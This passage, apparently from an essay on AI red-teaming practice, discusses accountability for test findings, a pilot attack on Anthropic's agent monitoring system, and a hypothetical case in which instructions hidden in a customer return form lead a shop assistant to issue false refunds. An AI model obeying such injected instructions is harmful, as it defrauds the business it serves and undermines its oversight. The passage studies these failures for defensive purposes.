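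The six releases are weaker evidence of theatre than they may seem. A company can reasonably release a model after fixing what testers found or judging the remaining risk acceptable. Feffer and Sinha chose cases with public reports and acknowledge that companies may do effective work in private. They also note that red teaming revealed harms in every case that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their criticism is strongest when a company cites red teaming as proof of safety but doesn't report what happened afterwards.

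Feffer and Sinha want to require each report to state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its stated goals, the repairs that followed and any other relevant evaluations. Their questions for red teams also include who will carry out each repair and how anyone will check that it works.

Majumdar and colleagues likewise want organisations to track findings, rank them by risk, repair them and verify that the repairs cause no new problems. Without these steps, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They do not expect an organisation to address every risk. Leaving a minor weakness alone can be sensible, but the organisation should record who made that decision and why.

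Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for evaluators who work inside AI companies. A senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response. The evaluators would publish a report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the company had not yet addressed, and keep testing whether earlier repairs still worked. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

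Some evidence suggests that such evaluators can find new weaknesses. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This short pilot does not show whether a named owner or a quarterly report speeds up repairs. An owner without a budget or the power to restrict the product could do little about a flaw like the one in the weather software.

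According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. California has created a system for approving outside evaluators but does not require developers to use them. A yearly audit could reveal findings that a company has left unresolved for months, but it would come too late to affect most release decisions.

### A hypothetical finding in three organisations

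In this hypothetical example, an online shop is ten days from releasing an assistant that reads customers' return forms and can issue refunds. On day 0, a tester hides instructions in a form, and the assistant refunds an item that the customer never bought. The attack works in 6 of 50 attempts.

An engineer can block the tester's exact wording in a day. A more lasting fix would take three weeks and would check every refund against the shop's order records in ordinary code, which the assistant cannot override.

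**A separate red team** writes a careful report, which its manager approves on day 4. The report waits in the product team's queue until day 7. With three days left, the product manager asks for a filter instead of the order check, and an engineer marks the finding as closed on day 8. The red team has moved on to another product, so nobody tries a reworded attack. The shop records a repair time of eight days, although the weakness is still there.

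**An embedded tester**, who sits with the developers, tells an engineer about the attack on the afternoon of day 0, and the filter is ready the next day. But she knows that automatic refunds are the new product's main attraction and that her colleagues have worked late for weeks to finish them. She describes the attack as a rare failure because it worked only 12% of the time. If attempts are independent, ten of them have about a 72% chance of producing at least one false refund. She mentions the order check in conversation but never writes it down, so the idea is lost when she changes jobs.

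**An outside contractor** may miss the weakness if the contract covers only what the assistant says, not the tools it can use. Suppose the contractor tests the refund tool anyway. The contractor's manager moves the finding to an appendix because it falls outside the contract, and lowers its rating in the hope of getting more work from the shop. The report arrives on day 14, when customers are already using the assistant. The contract does not cover a retest, so the shop decides for itself whether its filter is good enough.

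The shop could avoid most of these problems by releasing the assistant on day 10 with refunds switched off. Customers would still get answers, and employees would handle refunds until the order check was ready. Someone would need the authority to decide this even if the sales department objected. Before switching refunds back on, the shop would need a tester to attack the finished version with new wording, and it would have to set aside time or money for the separate team or the contractor to do this.
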